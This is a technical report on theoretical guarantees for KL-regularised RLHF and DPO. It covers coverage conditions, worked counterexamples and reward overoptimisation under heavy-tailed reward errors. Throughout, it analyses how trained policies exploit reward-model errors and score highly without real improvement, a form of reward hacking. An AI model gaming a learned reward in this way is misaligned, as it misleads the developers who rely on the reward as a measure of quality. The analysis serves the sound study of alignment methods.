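Song and colleagues build a counterexample with three responses, the third of which has zero probability under both the reference and the optimal policy π*. They construct a new policy by multiplying π*'s probabilities for the first two responses by exp(−√ε/β) and moving the leftover probability to the third. The implied reward is off by exactly √ε on every response the reference can produce, so the new policy meets the same accuracy requirement as before. With √ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it gives the third response 9.5% of the time. Because the reference never gives that response, the policy's reverse KL is infinite and J is minus infinity.

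This error doesn't show up in the DPO training loss. The labelled pairs contain only the two covered responses, and the loss depends only on the odds between them, which are the same as under π*. A policy that gave the uncovered response 99% of the time could have the same training loss. The figure is only 9.5% because the example generously assumes that DPO learns rewards to within √ε, with no unknown constant. Song and colleagues prove a similar failure for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which also trains directly on preference pairs.

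RLHF avoids the problem because the Gibbs policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response with zero reference probability keeps zero probability. The loss is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero. If it were 10⁻²⁰ instead, the DPO policy's KL penalty on that response would be about 0.42 reward points. At 10⁻²⁴⁹ it would be 5.4. Under RLHF with rewards that span one point, the response's probability could rise from 10⁻²⁰ to at most 2×10⁻¹⁶. Much of RLHF's advantage therefore comes from the bounded reward. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF could fail in the same example if the learned reward for the uncovered response grew without limit.

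They also prove that DPO succeeds under global coverage, with a loss of order C·√ε, where C is now the global coverage constant. So when the reference gives every response some probability, both methods have a guarantee of the same form, and RLHF's theoretical advantage is the gap between the two constants.

### Where the condition came from

KL-ball coverage is slightly older than this theorem. In April 2024, Chang, Zhan and colleagues used it in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* to analyse an algorithm that starts its training generations from partial responses in a dataset instead of from the bare prompt. They call their assumption "single-policy concentrability", but it bounds the density ratios of every policy in a KL ball, as well as those of one comparison policy.

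Their ball limits the KL at every partial response, whereas Song and colleagues' ball limits the average KL over prompts. A policy in the earlier ball therefore can't concentrate all its allowed KL on one prompt.

Chang and colleagues use a KL ball of radius T·r_max/β, where T is the number of policy updates and r_max is the largest total reward. The radius grows as the target loss shrinks, because a smaller target loss requires more updates and a smaller β. It requires a smaller β because they measure success by reward alone, without subtracting the penalty. For 53-token responses, rewards of at most 1, a target loss of 0.1 and a reference whose density ratios for the comparison policy are at most e, their settings give a radius of 8.5×10¹¹ nats per token.

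The factor T is unnecessary because their update rule keeps the divergence at each token below r_max/β, but this bound is still 1,590 nats. A ball of this size contains every policy unless the reference gives some token a probability below about 10⁻⁶⁹⁰, so the local condition is effectively global here. Song and colleagues avoid this by keeping the penalty in the objective, which lets both β and the radius stay fixed.

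### How much weaker it is than global coverage

Both papers point out that the ball's constant is finite for any finite radius. The global constant is also finite if there are finitely many responses and the reference gives each one a positive probability, so the comparison depends on how large the two constants are.

Let p be the smallest probability that the reference assigns to any response. The global constant is 1/p, because some policy gives that response every time. A policy within K nats of the reference can give it with probability at most q, the solution of kl(q, p) = K from the event calculation. A fixed KL limit allows larger ratios for rarer responses, so the rarest response determines the KL ball's local constant. That constant is q/p, which is q times the global one.

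| Smallest p | Global constant | Ball of 1 nat | Ball of 10 nats | Gibbs policies, rewards spanning 10β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 95,000 | 760,000 | 22,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 2×10¹⁸ | 2×10¹⁹ | 22,000 |
| 10⁻²⁴⁹ | 10²⁴⁹ | 2×10²⁴⁶ | 2×10²⁴⁷ | 22,000 |

The last row matches the summarisation experiment, where a limit of 10 nats makes the constant 57 times smaller. Even with this improvement, guaranteeing a loss of 0.1 would require a reward error of around 10⁻²⁵⁰ instead of 10⁻²⁵², so the theorem holds for a full-support language model but its bound is too loose to be useful.

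Requiring coverage only within the KL ball helps when the reference never produces some responses. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two responses and gives a third none, the global constant is infinite, while the ball's constant is at most 2. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so developers would have to create the zeros, for instance by restricting the reference to its 50 most likely tokens at each step. Even then, there would be about 10⁹⁰ possible summaries of 53 tokens, and the constant for a ball of radius 10 nats would exceed 10⁸⁸.

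A much larger gain comes from the shape of the trained policy. Zhao and colleagues observe that the theorem needs coverage only for Gibbs policies of candidate rewards, since exact optimisation never produces anything else. As noted earlier, the density ratios of such policies have a ceiling, here exp(2R′/β), which gives the last column of the table. If the true reward also stays within ±R′, putting this ratio into the improved bound gives

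J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2·exp(R′/β)·√ε,

with no coverage assumption at all. For rewards that span one point and β = 0.1, a loss of 0.1 requires ε of about 10⁻⁷. That is demanding, but it is at least a number one can write down without an exponent in the hundreds. The price is an exponential dependence on 1/β: at β = 0.02 the requirement becomes 5×10⁻²⁵.

Real training only approximates the optimum, so a policy from a run that stopped early need not have the Gibbs form, and its density ratios can exceed exp(2R′/β). It will usually still satisfy the lemma and lie in the ball. Ball coverage also protects against such policies, which is the best argument for keeping the broader condition.

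### When labels on some responses inform others

A good objection to these enormous constants is that density ratios treat each response as unrelated to every other, as if a reward model could score only the summaries it was trained on. In practice, a reward model scores features that many responses share.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, each described by two numbers, (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reward is a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights 1 and 10, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make the last response the worst and contradict its conclusion.) The reference gives all three responses equal probability, but in this example the labelled pairs come from a separate source that contains only the first two.

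The labels show a reward gap of 4.5 between the responses with features (1, 0) and (½, ½). The reward is linear in the features, and moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) changes them twice as much, so the gap between (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be 9. The reward model can therefore identify (0, 1) as the best response, even though that response is absent from the labelled data and its density ratio relative to that data is infinite. Training on this reward lowers the probability of both labelled responses and raises that of the unseen one.

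*Feature coverage* measures whether the data support this kind of extrapolation. It requires the average of φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) under each policy to stay below a constant, where φ(y) is the feature vector of response y and Σ is the average of φ(y)φ(y)ᵀ over the labelled data. If the data contain the first two responses equally often, φ(y)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(y) is 2 for each of them and 10 for the unseen response. So the squared error on the unseen response is at most ten times the average squared error on the data.

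Zhao and colleagues extend the idea to reward functions that need not be linear. Their constant D² is the smallest number for which every pair of candidate rewards r₁ and r₂ satisfies

[r₁(y) − r₂(y)]² ≤ D²·E_ref[(r₁ − r₂)²]

at every response to every prompt, with the average on the right running over prompts as well. For preference data, they allow a constant shift for each prompt and replace the average on the right with a variance. If the true reward is one of the candidates, the learned reward is off by at most D·√ε on any single response, and the loss is at most 2D·√ε whatever the density ratios are. For linear rewards with d features, some data distribution achieves a D² of order d. With 4,096 features, that means thousands instead of 10²⁴⁷.

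Neither a small D² nor KL-ball coverage implies the other. A reward based on a handful of features can have a small D² even when the ball's constant is extremely large. In the other direction, if there are a million equally common prompts, each with two responses that the reference gives equally often, no density ratio can exceed 2, so KL-ball coverage holds. But D² is 2 million if two candidate rewards can differ on a single response to a single prompt and agree everywhere else.

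It is hard to say how much this helps a real reward model. The favourable figure of order d holds for the best possible data distribution, and there is no particular reason to expect a reference policy to produce that distribution. A neural network's features also change during training. If the network is flexible enough to change its score for one rare response without changing its other scores, D² is at least as large as the global constant.

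Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In the first simulation, 100 responses had 16 features each, and 10,000 labelled pairs came from the first 50 responses. On-policy RL and DPO both raised the probability of the best response, which was not in any labelled pair. In the second, they used 500 responses without features and labelled pairs from only half of them. DPO then raised the average probability of the unlabelled responses, although it had no information about them. The first simulation gave the learner the right features in advance, so it shows that extrapolation is possible but gives little evidence of how far a language model's reward extrapolates correctly.

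### How later work uses the condition

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies KL-ball coverage to training with several reference models. It shows that a weighted sum of reverse KL penalties is equivalent to a single penalty towards a combined reference, the normalised geometric mean of the individual models. The combined reference can produce a response only if every individual model can. The paper's bound on the loss falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled pairs, but it is still multiplied by the ball's constant.

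Combining models can improve coverage. Suppose one reference gives three responses probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and another gives them 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. Each has a global constant of 100. Their equally weighted geometric mean, once normalized, gives the last response a probability of 0.048, so its constant is 21. Aminian and colleagues also argue that the KL ball around the combined reference is smaller than the one around each model, but this isn't true in general. In this example, the combination is 1.6 nats from each of its parts, so if the radius is less than that, the ball around the combination contains a policy that the other two balls don't.

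The matching condition for training with a forward KL penalty is defined on policies whose forward KL from the reference is small, and it is hardly weaker than global coverage. Raising any response to probability q takes at most log(1/(1−q)) nats of forward KL, however rare the response is. One nat is enough to reach 63%, even for a response that the reference never produces, in which case the coverage constant is infinite. A local condition therefore helps with missing support only under reverse KL.

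*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September 2026, gives a cleaner version of the theorem that compares the trained policy with the best policy inside the ball, so π* does not need to lie there. The proof also does not require exact optimisation, because every policy is exactly optimal for its own implied reward β·log(π/π_ref). The bound is then C times the root-mean-square error of that implied reward on pairs of reference responses. The theorem does not show that training makes this error small. It also assumes a hard KL limit, while the practical algorithm just shrinks its steps as its estimate of the divergence grows.

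### What the theorem left open

Song and colleagues list the KL-ball coverage condition among their paper's limitations, because it is "not clear" whether on-policy RLHF needs it. A small ball constant isn't strictly necessary for exact optimisation with bounded rewards, since the exponential bound above already works when the constant is 10²⁴⁷. But that bound becomes useless as β falls, and it does not cover policies that only approximate the optimum. The harder question is which weaker condition, if any, would give a useful guarantee in those cases.

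The obvious candidate is single-policy coverage. Wenhao Zhan and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is enough for an algorithm with explicit pessimism. Song and colleagues consider that algorithm computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models. For ordinary RLHF, they conjecture that "it is not possible to achieve meaningful regret under the single policy coverage condition" (this report calls regret "loss"). They think the KL penalty is too weak to induce pessimism because it permits such large density ratios. They do not prove the conjecture, and suggest a lower bound as future work.

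The improved form of the theorem shows where the difficulty lies. With separate constants for the two policies, the loss is at most

√(C_π*·ε) + √(C_π̂·ε).

Single-policy coverage limits the first term but not C_π̂. Pessimism would remove the second term, but the KL penalty does not, because it does not depend on how uncertain the reward is.

Whether the conjecture is true depends on what "meaningful" means, which the paper does not define. If β and the reward range are fixed, the exponential bound goes to zero as ε does, so RLHF eventually succeeds without any coverage assumption. The conjecture can therefore only be true as a quantitative claim that every bound based on C_π*, ε and the reward range gets drastically worse as β shrinks.

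## Examples where the optimal policy is well covered and RLHF still fails

Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF needs more than coverage of π*. A prompt with only two possible responses is enough to test this, and the example has an exact solution. RLHF fails badly when β is small and works well when β is large, so the example supports the conjecture only in part.

### One rare response with an inflated score

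Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response with a small probability p and a good response otherwise. The reward model scores the good response correctly but scores the bad one far too high.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 − p | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Bad | p | 0 | 1 |

The squared error is 1 on the bad response and 0 on the good one, so the reward error under the reference is ε = p. The optimal policy π* gives the bad response even less often than the reference does. Its density ratio to the reference never exceeds 1/(1−p), so single-policy coverage holds with C only slightly above 1.

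RLHF returns the Gibbs policy for the learned reward. Under that policy the odds of the bad response against the good one are

[p/(1−p)]·exp(1/(2β)).

At β = 1/(2·ln(1/p)), the exponential equals 1/p and the policy gives the bad response about half the time. For p = 10⁻⁶, this β is 0.036 and the loss is 1/2 − β·ln 2, or 0.47. Lost reward accounts for 0.25 of the loss, and the other 0.22 is the KL penalty on a policy 6.2 nats from the reference. A guarantee of order C·√ε that used the single-policy constant would have bounded the loss at around 0.001.

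With p fixed at 10⁻⁶, the outcome changes quickly with β:

| β | Probability of the bad response | Lost true reward | Loss (penalised objective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% | 0.00007 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| 0.04 | 21% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.036 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.03 | 95% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | over 99.99% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

The change is abrupt because the penalty grows so slowly with rarity. A policy that always gives the bad response pays β·ln(1/p), and making the response ten times rarer adds only 2.3β to that price. Once the price falls below the half point that the reward model offers for switching, the policy switches. (The loss dips again in the last row because the same switch costs less at a smaller β.)

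As p shrinks towards zero with β = 1/(2·ln(1/p)), the reward error goes to zero and C goes to 1, but the loss rises towards 1/2. So no bound that depends only on C, ε and the reward range, and that shrinks to zero with ε, can hold for every β. This proves the conjecture in its strongest sensible reading.

KL-ball coverage does reveal the problem. The learned rewards span half a point, so the ball has radius 1/(2β) = 13.8 nats. The policy that always gives the bad response has exactly this divergence, so the ball's coverage constant is a million. The improved form of the theorem, 2·√(C·ε), then gives a bound of 2. The true loss is about a quarter of that, so the large constant reflects a real danger, at least in this example.

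### How many labels it takes to notice

The example above assumes the reward model's mistake, and a preference dataset can fail to correct it. Suppose the dataset has n labelled pairs, and each of the 2n responses is the bad one with probability p = 1/n. The bad response never appears with probability (1 − 1/n)²ⁿ, which is about 13.5% for large n. In that case every pair compares the good response with itself, so the labels are random, with even odds, and any score for the bad response fits the data equally well.

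If the fitted score happens to be 1, the odds of the bad response under RLHF are about exp(1/(2β))/n, where n is the number of pairs. The failure can therefore persist until n reaches roughly exp(1/(2β)), which is 22,000 at β = 0.05 and 7×10¹⁰ at β = 0.02. Beyond that point, the odds keep falling in proportion to 1/n, and ten times as many pairs reduce the probability of the bad response to 9%.

This is a worst-case statement, in which the problem changes with n. For any fixed p, a large enough dataset will contain the bad response, and the labels will then start to correct its score. The example shows that no one can guarantee that 22,000 pairs are enough at β = 0.05 without knowing which problem they have.

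The penalised objective allows a more extreme example. Suppose all responses have true reward 0, but the reward model gives one rare response a reward of 1. Then π* is the reference policy, so C = 1. The learned policy gives the rare response probability one half when its reference probability is p = exp(−1/β). This failure can persist until n is about exp(1/β), or 5×10⁸ pairs at β = 0.05. The loss at that β is 0.47, all of it from the KL penalty. The true reward is unchanged, so this is a failure of RLHF only if drifting from the reference counts as a loss in itself.

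These examples depend on bad luck in both the sampling and how the reward model settles a tie. A reward model that gave unfamiliar responses low scores would avoid the failure, and pessimism does this by design. But the bad luck matters less when there are many rare responses. Suppose a billion bad responses share 1% of the reference's probability, and the reward model assigns 0 or 1 at random to each one missing from its training data. A dataset of 22,000 pairs contains about 440 of them, so nearly all the others get random scores, and about half are overrated. At β = 0.1 the policy produces an overrated response 43% of the time, and the loss is 0.37. Underrated responses cannot offset this, because the policy avoids them.

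The weak point of the billion-response version is its assumption that the reward model can only guess about bad responses it hasn't seen. A real reward model that had seen 440 bad responses would probably have learned something about the others, for the same reasons that feature coverage can be much better than density ratios imply.

### The four-response example

Huang and colleagues published a similar construction, though they measure success differently. Their example has one prompt, four responses and two candidate reward functions, r₁ and r₂:

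| Response | π_ref | r₁ (true) | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a₁ | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| a₃ | (n−2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

With constant probability, none of the n labelled pairs contains a₁ or a₂. The two candidates then fit the data equally well, so the learned reward model may be r₂.

No algorithm can be expected to find a₁, the best response, since the data contain no information about it. So Huang and colleagues compare the trained policy with one that always answers a₀, which earns 1/2 and has a density ratio of only 2. They compare true reward, with no KL penalty subtracted. For every β up to 1/(2·ln n), the Gibbs policy for r₂ falls short of the a₀ policy by a constant. At the top of that range, it splits its answers almost evenly between a₀ and a₂ and earns about 1/4. For any smaller β, every response in the data is less likely than under the reference,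 because probability has moved to a₂, which no labeller saw.

The paper presents the example as a failure of DPO, but its version of DPO chooses between the Gibbs policies of r₁ and r₂, so it returns the same policy as RLHF with exact optimisation.

In the one-prompt version, some choices of β do give a good tradeoff, although they write that none does here. At β = 1/ln n, the weight exp(1/(2β)) is only √n. The policy then gives a₀ with probability about √n/(√n + 2) and falls short by about 1/√n. With n = 10,000, doubling β from 0.054 to 0.109 cuts the shortfall from 0.25 to 0.01. The 1/√n rate matches the one Huang and colleagues prove for their own method, which adds a chi-squared penalty.

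How much this matters depends on whether RLHF is judged by the penalised objective or by true reward alone. In the first case, β is part of the objective, so changing it changes the problem. In the second, β is a setting to tune, so a convincing counterexample has to show that RLHF fails at every value of β.

### A version that defeats every β

Proposition A.1, in the appendix of the same paper, does this by adding a second prompt. Both prompts are equally common and have the same reference probabilities as before. The original prompt keeps the rewards in the table above. On the new one, a₀ earns a small reward ζ = ln 2/(2·ln n), everything else earns 0, and both candidate reward functions are correct.

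No value of β works well on both prompts. If β is at most 1/(2·ln n), the policy overuses a₂ on the original prompt, and its average true reward is at least 1/16 below that of always answering a₀. If β is larger, the penalty is too strong for the policy to exploit a reward as small as ζ, so it gives a₀ at most two thirds of the time on the added prompt, and the average shortfall is at least ln 2/(16·ln n). This second bound is about 0.003 at a million pairs, but squaring the number of pairs only halves it. The chi-squared method's shortfall on the same problem is of order 1/√n.

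Huang and colleagues show that the unlucky dataset occurs with probability at least 6%. Their proof counts one response per labelled pair instead of two, but the bound still holds when both are counted, because the probability is then (1 − 1/n)²ⁿ, which is at least 6.25% for n ≥ 2.

The proposition also covers DPO+SFT, a popular modification that adds a supervised term rewarding the policy for keeping the reference's responses likely. The term doesn't help here because it has the same value for the Gibbs policies of r₁ and r₂. These policies differ only by swapping the probabilities of a₁ and a₂, which are equally rare under the reference.

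Proposition A.1 comes close to the lower bound that Song and colleagues asked for, but the reference does not cover π* at the values of β where RLHF fails on the original prompt. At those values, π* gives a₁ at least about half the time, and its density ratio there is of order n. The large-β half of the result also does not hold under the penalised objective. The learned reward is correct on the added prompt, so RLHF returns exactly π* and the loss is zero. The comparison with a₀ at small β does carry over. On the original prompt at β = 1/(2·ln n), the trained policy's penalised value is about 1/2 − β·ln 2 below that of always answering a₀, the same gap as in the two-response case.

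### Earlier results for linear rewards

The oldest of these negative results has no KL penalty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study rewards that are linear in known features. They fit the reward by maximum likelihood and then always pick the response with the highest estimated reward. Their Theorem 3.9 gives a problem with four responses in which this greedy policy's expected true reward is at least 0.1 below that of the best response for every sample size n > 1, even though the data cover the best response well in feature space.

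A pessimistic version succeeds on the same problem, with a loss of order 1/√n. It considers every reward function statistically compatible with the labels, scores each policy by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the policy with the highest score.

A greedy policy is the limit of the Gibbs policy as β goes to zero. In the two-response example, failure can persist at exp(1/(2β)) pairs. This number goes to infinity in that limit, so one would expect a greedy policy to have a loss that persists at every n.

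Zhu and colleagues were more hopeful about the penalty. They suggest that the usual regularisation in policy training acts as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, and they offer their theorem as a rationale for this regularisation. In the two-response example, the penalty holds back an unseen response that the reward model overrates by half a point if β is fixed above 1/(2·ln n), but not if β is below that value.

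The results so far differ in what they compare and how they keep score:

| Example | Comparator | Yardstick | Where training fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses | π*, C ≈ 1 | Penalised objective or true reward | β up to about 1/(2·ln(1/p)) |
| All responses equally good | π* = π_ref, C = 1 | Penalised objective only | β up to about 1/ln(1/p) |
| Four responses, one prompt | Always a₀, ratio 2 | True reward | β up to 1/(2·ln n) |
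| Four responses, two prompts | Always a₀, ratio 2 | True reward | Every β, though only by order 1/ln n when β is large |
| Linear rewards, greedy policy | Best response | True reward | Every n above 1 |

### Why the failure disappears at a fixed β

All the RLHF examples with a large loss need β to shrink as the reward error does. If β stays put, the ceiling on the Gibbs policy's density ratio, mentioned earlier, prevents the failure. The ratio is exp(r̂(y)/β)/Z. For learned rewards between −R and R, the numerator is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least exp(−R/β), so

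π̂(y)/π_ref(y) ≤ exp(2R/β).

The cap does not depend on p. When all responses are equally good, rewards span one point and the cap is exp(1/β). At even odds, the policy reaches half the cap. For β = 0.05, this happens at a reward error of 2×10⁻⁹, and an error a hundred times smaller reduces the loss to 0.009.

This cap gave the bound 2·exp(R/β)·√ε in the discussion of KL-ball coverage, and the same example shows that the exponential factor is necessary. At even odds the bound equals 2 and the loss is a little under 1/2, so we cannot replace exp(R/β) with a polynomial in 1/β and keep the rest of the bound.

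Xiong and colleagues find that, in the limit of infinite data, DPO converges to π* whenever π* has a finite density ratio to the data, however large, provided the candidate policies can produce only the responses that π* can. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) shows that when β is positive, the cap lets an algorithm discard policies with very large ratios before it sees any data.

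Finite-sample guarantees also exist without pessimism, and they carry the expected exponential factor. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites one, proportional to exp(1/β)/β, for the plain Gibbs policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) proves one for multi-step decisions. It assumes only single-policy coverage and measures loss by the penalised objective, which are the two conditions in the conjecture. Its exponent grows with the square of the number of steps, and adding pessimism removes the explicit exponential.

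### Policies that only approximate the optimum

The cap on the density ratio holds for the exact Gibbs policy, which real training does not reach. Suppose again that all responses are equally good and β = 0.05. A policy that gives a response of reference probability 10⁻²⁰ 1% of the time is only 0.02 below the optimum, but its density ratio is 10¹⁸, against a cap of 5×10⁸ for exact policies. Discarding policies with large ratios is therefore safe when looking for the exact optimum, but nearly optimal policies can far exceed the cap.

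This matters when the reward model is wrong about such a response. If β = 0.1 and the reward model overrates a response of reference probability p = 10⁻⁹ by one point, the exact Gibbs policy produces that response 0.002% of the time and loses almost nothing. A policy that scores 0.1 below the maximum on the learned objective can produce it 13% of the time, for a true loss of 0.23. The part of that loss beyond 0.1 vanishes as the response gets rarer, but only at the logarithmic rate that applies to any policy within a fixed KL distance, whereas the exact policy's loss falls in direct proportion to p.

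Optimisation can also go wrong when the reward is perfect. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method that PPO builds on. Its example has one prompt, exact gradients and a starting model that gives an optimal response at least one time in six. As the average reward rises, the probability of the optimal response first collapses. To get within δ of the best reward, training has to pass through a stage where that probability is exponentially small in 1/√δ. The gradient nearly vanishes there, and recovery takes exponentially many steps.

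A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent this. The penalty has to be weak, with β of order δ or less, or the policy could never get within δ of the best reward. Reverse KL also penalises dropping a response very little. If the reference gives a response a sixth of the time, dropping it entirely adds at most ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats, to the divergence. The failure is measured in true reward and comes from the path that training takes, since an exact optimiser would have no difficulty with the same problem.

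That paper's remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy at intervals and keep the penalty strong in between. This works when the reward is correct, but with a learned reward it brings back the earlier problem. Each round, if solved exactly, multiplies the policy by another factor of exp(r̂/β), so k rounds have the same effect as dividing β by k. In the two-response example with p = 10⁻⁶, the policy gives the bad response 0.015% of the time after one round at β = 0.1. Five rounds are equivalent to β = 0.02, and the policy then gives the bad response almost every time.

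### Where the conjecture holds

For exact optimisation with rewards that span one point, the boundary lies near β = 1/ln(1/ε). At that value the loss can be close to 1/2 even though the reference covers π* perfectly. In the other direction, the bound from the cap guarantees a loss of at most δ once

β ≥ 1/(ln(1/ε) − 2·ln(2/δ)).

With ε = 10⁻⁶, RLHF can fail at β = 0.072, but its loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.1 when β ≥ 0.13. Song and colleagues' conjecture holds below this boundary but fails as worded above it, because RLHF achieves a small loss there.

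A training run's side of the boundary depends on the ratio of the reward range to β. For a response too rare to appear among n pairs, the boundary is at a β of roughly the reward range divided by ln n. With 100,000 pairs, that is 0.087 for a reward range of one point and 0.26 for a range of three points. With the three-point range, a run at β = 0.1 would be well inside the region where the conjecture holds, and in the worst case it would stay there until the dataset reached 10¹³ pairs.

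Song and colleagues asked for a lower bound with π* as the comparator and performance measured by the penalised objective. No paper up to December 2026 appears to state one, although the two-response calculation gives one in a few lines. The harder open cases involve several steps and a random environment. Single-step problems no longer need pessimism when β is large, but *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether these harder cases do.

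## Reward errors with heavy tails or no bound

The guarantees so far assume that the learned reward is bounded. RLHF can fail when it is unbounded, but Song and colleagues consider that case unrealistic, because a neural network would have to output an unbounded value and because developers routinely clip or normalise rewards during training.

A language model gives every response some probability, so a finite score is enough to cause the failure. As in the two-response example, the score of a response with probability p only has to exceed the others by about β·log(1/p). At β = 0.1, that is 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million response and 57 points for one with probability 10⁻²⁴⁹. Mroueh (2024) notes in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that reward models normally end in a linear layer, so their architecture does not limit their scores.

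Clipping limits the reward, but normalising may not. Normalising subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, so an extreme score stays extreme. If developers compute the mean and standard deviation once, in advance, the reward remains unbounded. If they recompute them for every batch of n responses, no score can be more than √(n−1) standard deviations from the mean, but that limit is still 22.6 for a batch of 512.

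### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward has a *heavy* upper tail if the probability of scoring above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(a·t)·P(r̂ > t) goes to infinity for every positive a. Power laws and the lognormal distribution have heavy tails. Tails that are not heavy are *light*, as in the normal and exponential distributions.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, limiting the KL divergence does not bound the average learned reward. For any target M and any positive ε, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a reverse KL below ε. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average gain under these policies goes to zero as ε does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

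The event calculation from earlier explains the result. A policy within K nats of the reference can give a rare event of reference probability p a probability of roughly K/log(1/p). If the event is "the score exceeds t", this adds about

K·t / log(1/P(r̂ > t))

to the average score. With a heavy tail, the denominator grows more slowly than t, so the gain has no limit. The published proof raises the event's probability to c/t and leaves the relative probabilities of the responses inside it unchanged. The average then rises by at least about c, while the KL goes to zero as t grows.

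Suppose all responses are equally good and the learned reward exceeds the true one by a Pareto-distributed error X, with P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1 under the reference policy. The average error is 1.5 under that policy, and 1.5·t among responses whose error exceeds t. The table shows how much KL divergence is needed to raise the average learned reward by 10 points.

| Threshold t | Reference probability of X > t | Probability under the trained policy | Reverse KL (nats) |
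|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.67% | 0.098 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.067% | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00067% | 0.00019 |

The true reward is the same in every row. "Catastrophic" means that the learned reward rises sharply while the policy gets no better, though it doesn't necessarily get worse. In the last row, a user would have to read about 150,000 responses to find an overrated one.

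The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. With a heavy tail, the normalising constant of the Gibbs policy is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think penalised training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL. They worry more about training that holds the KL near a fixed target. They argue informally, about a toy model, that once the learned reward is large, a policy can gain more by making its few overrated responses more extreme than by keeping the rest good.

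They also show that the same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Suppose an optimiser keeps only the responses that score above a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward and is independent of it, the average true reward falls back to the reference's average as the threshold rises.

### The square-root limit for light tails

Light tails do limit what a KL budget can buy. A reward is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ if log E_ref[exp(λ(r − E_ref[r]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. Mroueh shows that every policy within K nats of the reference then satisfies

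E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √(2σ²K).

The proof substitutes the sub-Gaussian condition into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and chooses the best λ. For somewhat heavier tails, such as those of an exponential distribution, the bound has an additional term proportional to K. With a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 10 nats, the largest gain any training algorithm can achieve is 4.5 for normally distributed rewards and 12.6 for exponential ones.

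Mroueh suggests that a reference policy with heavier-tailed rewards would raise this ceiling. Kwa and colleagues warn about the same property. The two views are compatible because the bound applies to any score, whether or not the gain in it is real.

Applying the inequality to the reward error instead of the reward gives a guarantee that doesn't require the error to be bounded. But σ can be far larger than the error's standard deviation. An error of one point on a one-in-a-million event has a standard deviation of 0.001, while the smallest valid σ is 0.19. At 10 nats the correct bound is 0.85, close to the exact worst case of 0.76 found earlier. Using the standard deviation would wrongly give 0.0045. The guarantee therefore depends on the sub-Gaussian assumption, which a small error on held-out data does not establish.

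### Why independence matters

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward goes to infinity as β goes to zero. This follows mainly from independence. The Gibbs weight exp(r̂/β) splits into one factor for the true reward and another for the error, so when the two are independent, the policy favours good responses as strongly as if there were no error. When the error and the true reward are both normal with equal variance, exactly half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward.

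The theorem requires a slightly stronger condition than the paper's definition of light tails. Let the true reward be standard normal and the error exponential with mean 1. The Gibbs policy then exists only for β above 1. As β approaches 1, the learned reward goes to infinity, but the gain in true reward stays below 1. This doesn't happen if the error's tails are lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are.

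Without independence, the result can fail even for normal errors that average zero at every level of true reward. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. Responses within one standard deviation of average have errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. The highest scores come almost entirely from near-average responses with large errors, so the limiting true reward is finite rather than infinite. The paper gives this limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, because the better near-average responses need less error to reach a high score.

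Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) find the same problem in best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference and keeps the highest-scoring one (*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*). Suppose scores for correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, and correct answers score one point higher on average. Accuracy then improves with N at first but eventually falls toward zero. By their estimate, the best wrong answer scores as high as the best correct one at around seven samples.

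Their analysis does not cover KL-penalised training, but the Gibbs policy behaves similarly. With the same numbers, RLHF makes the odds of a correct answer lower than the reference policy's when β is below 0.625, and 37 times lower when β is 0.3.

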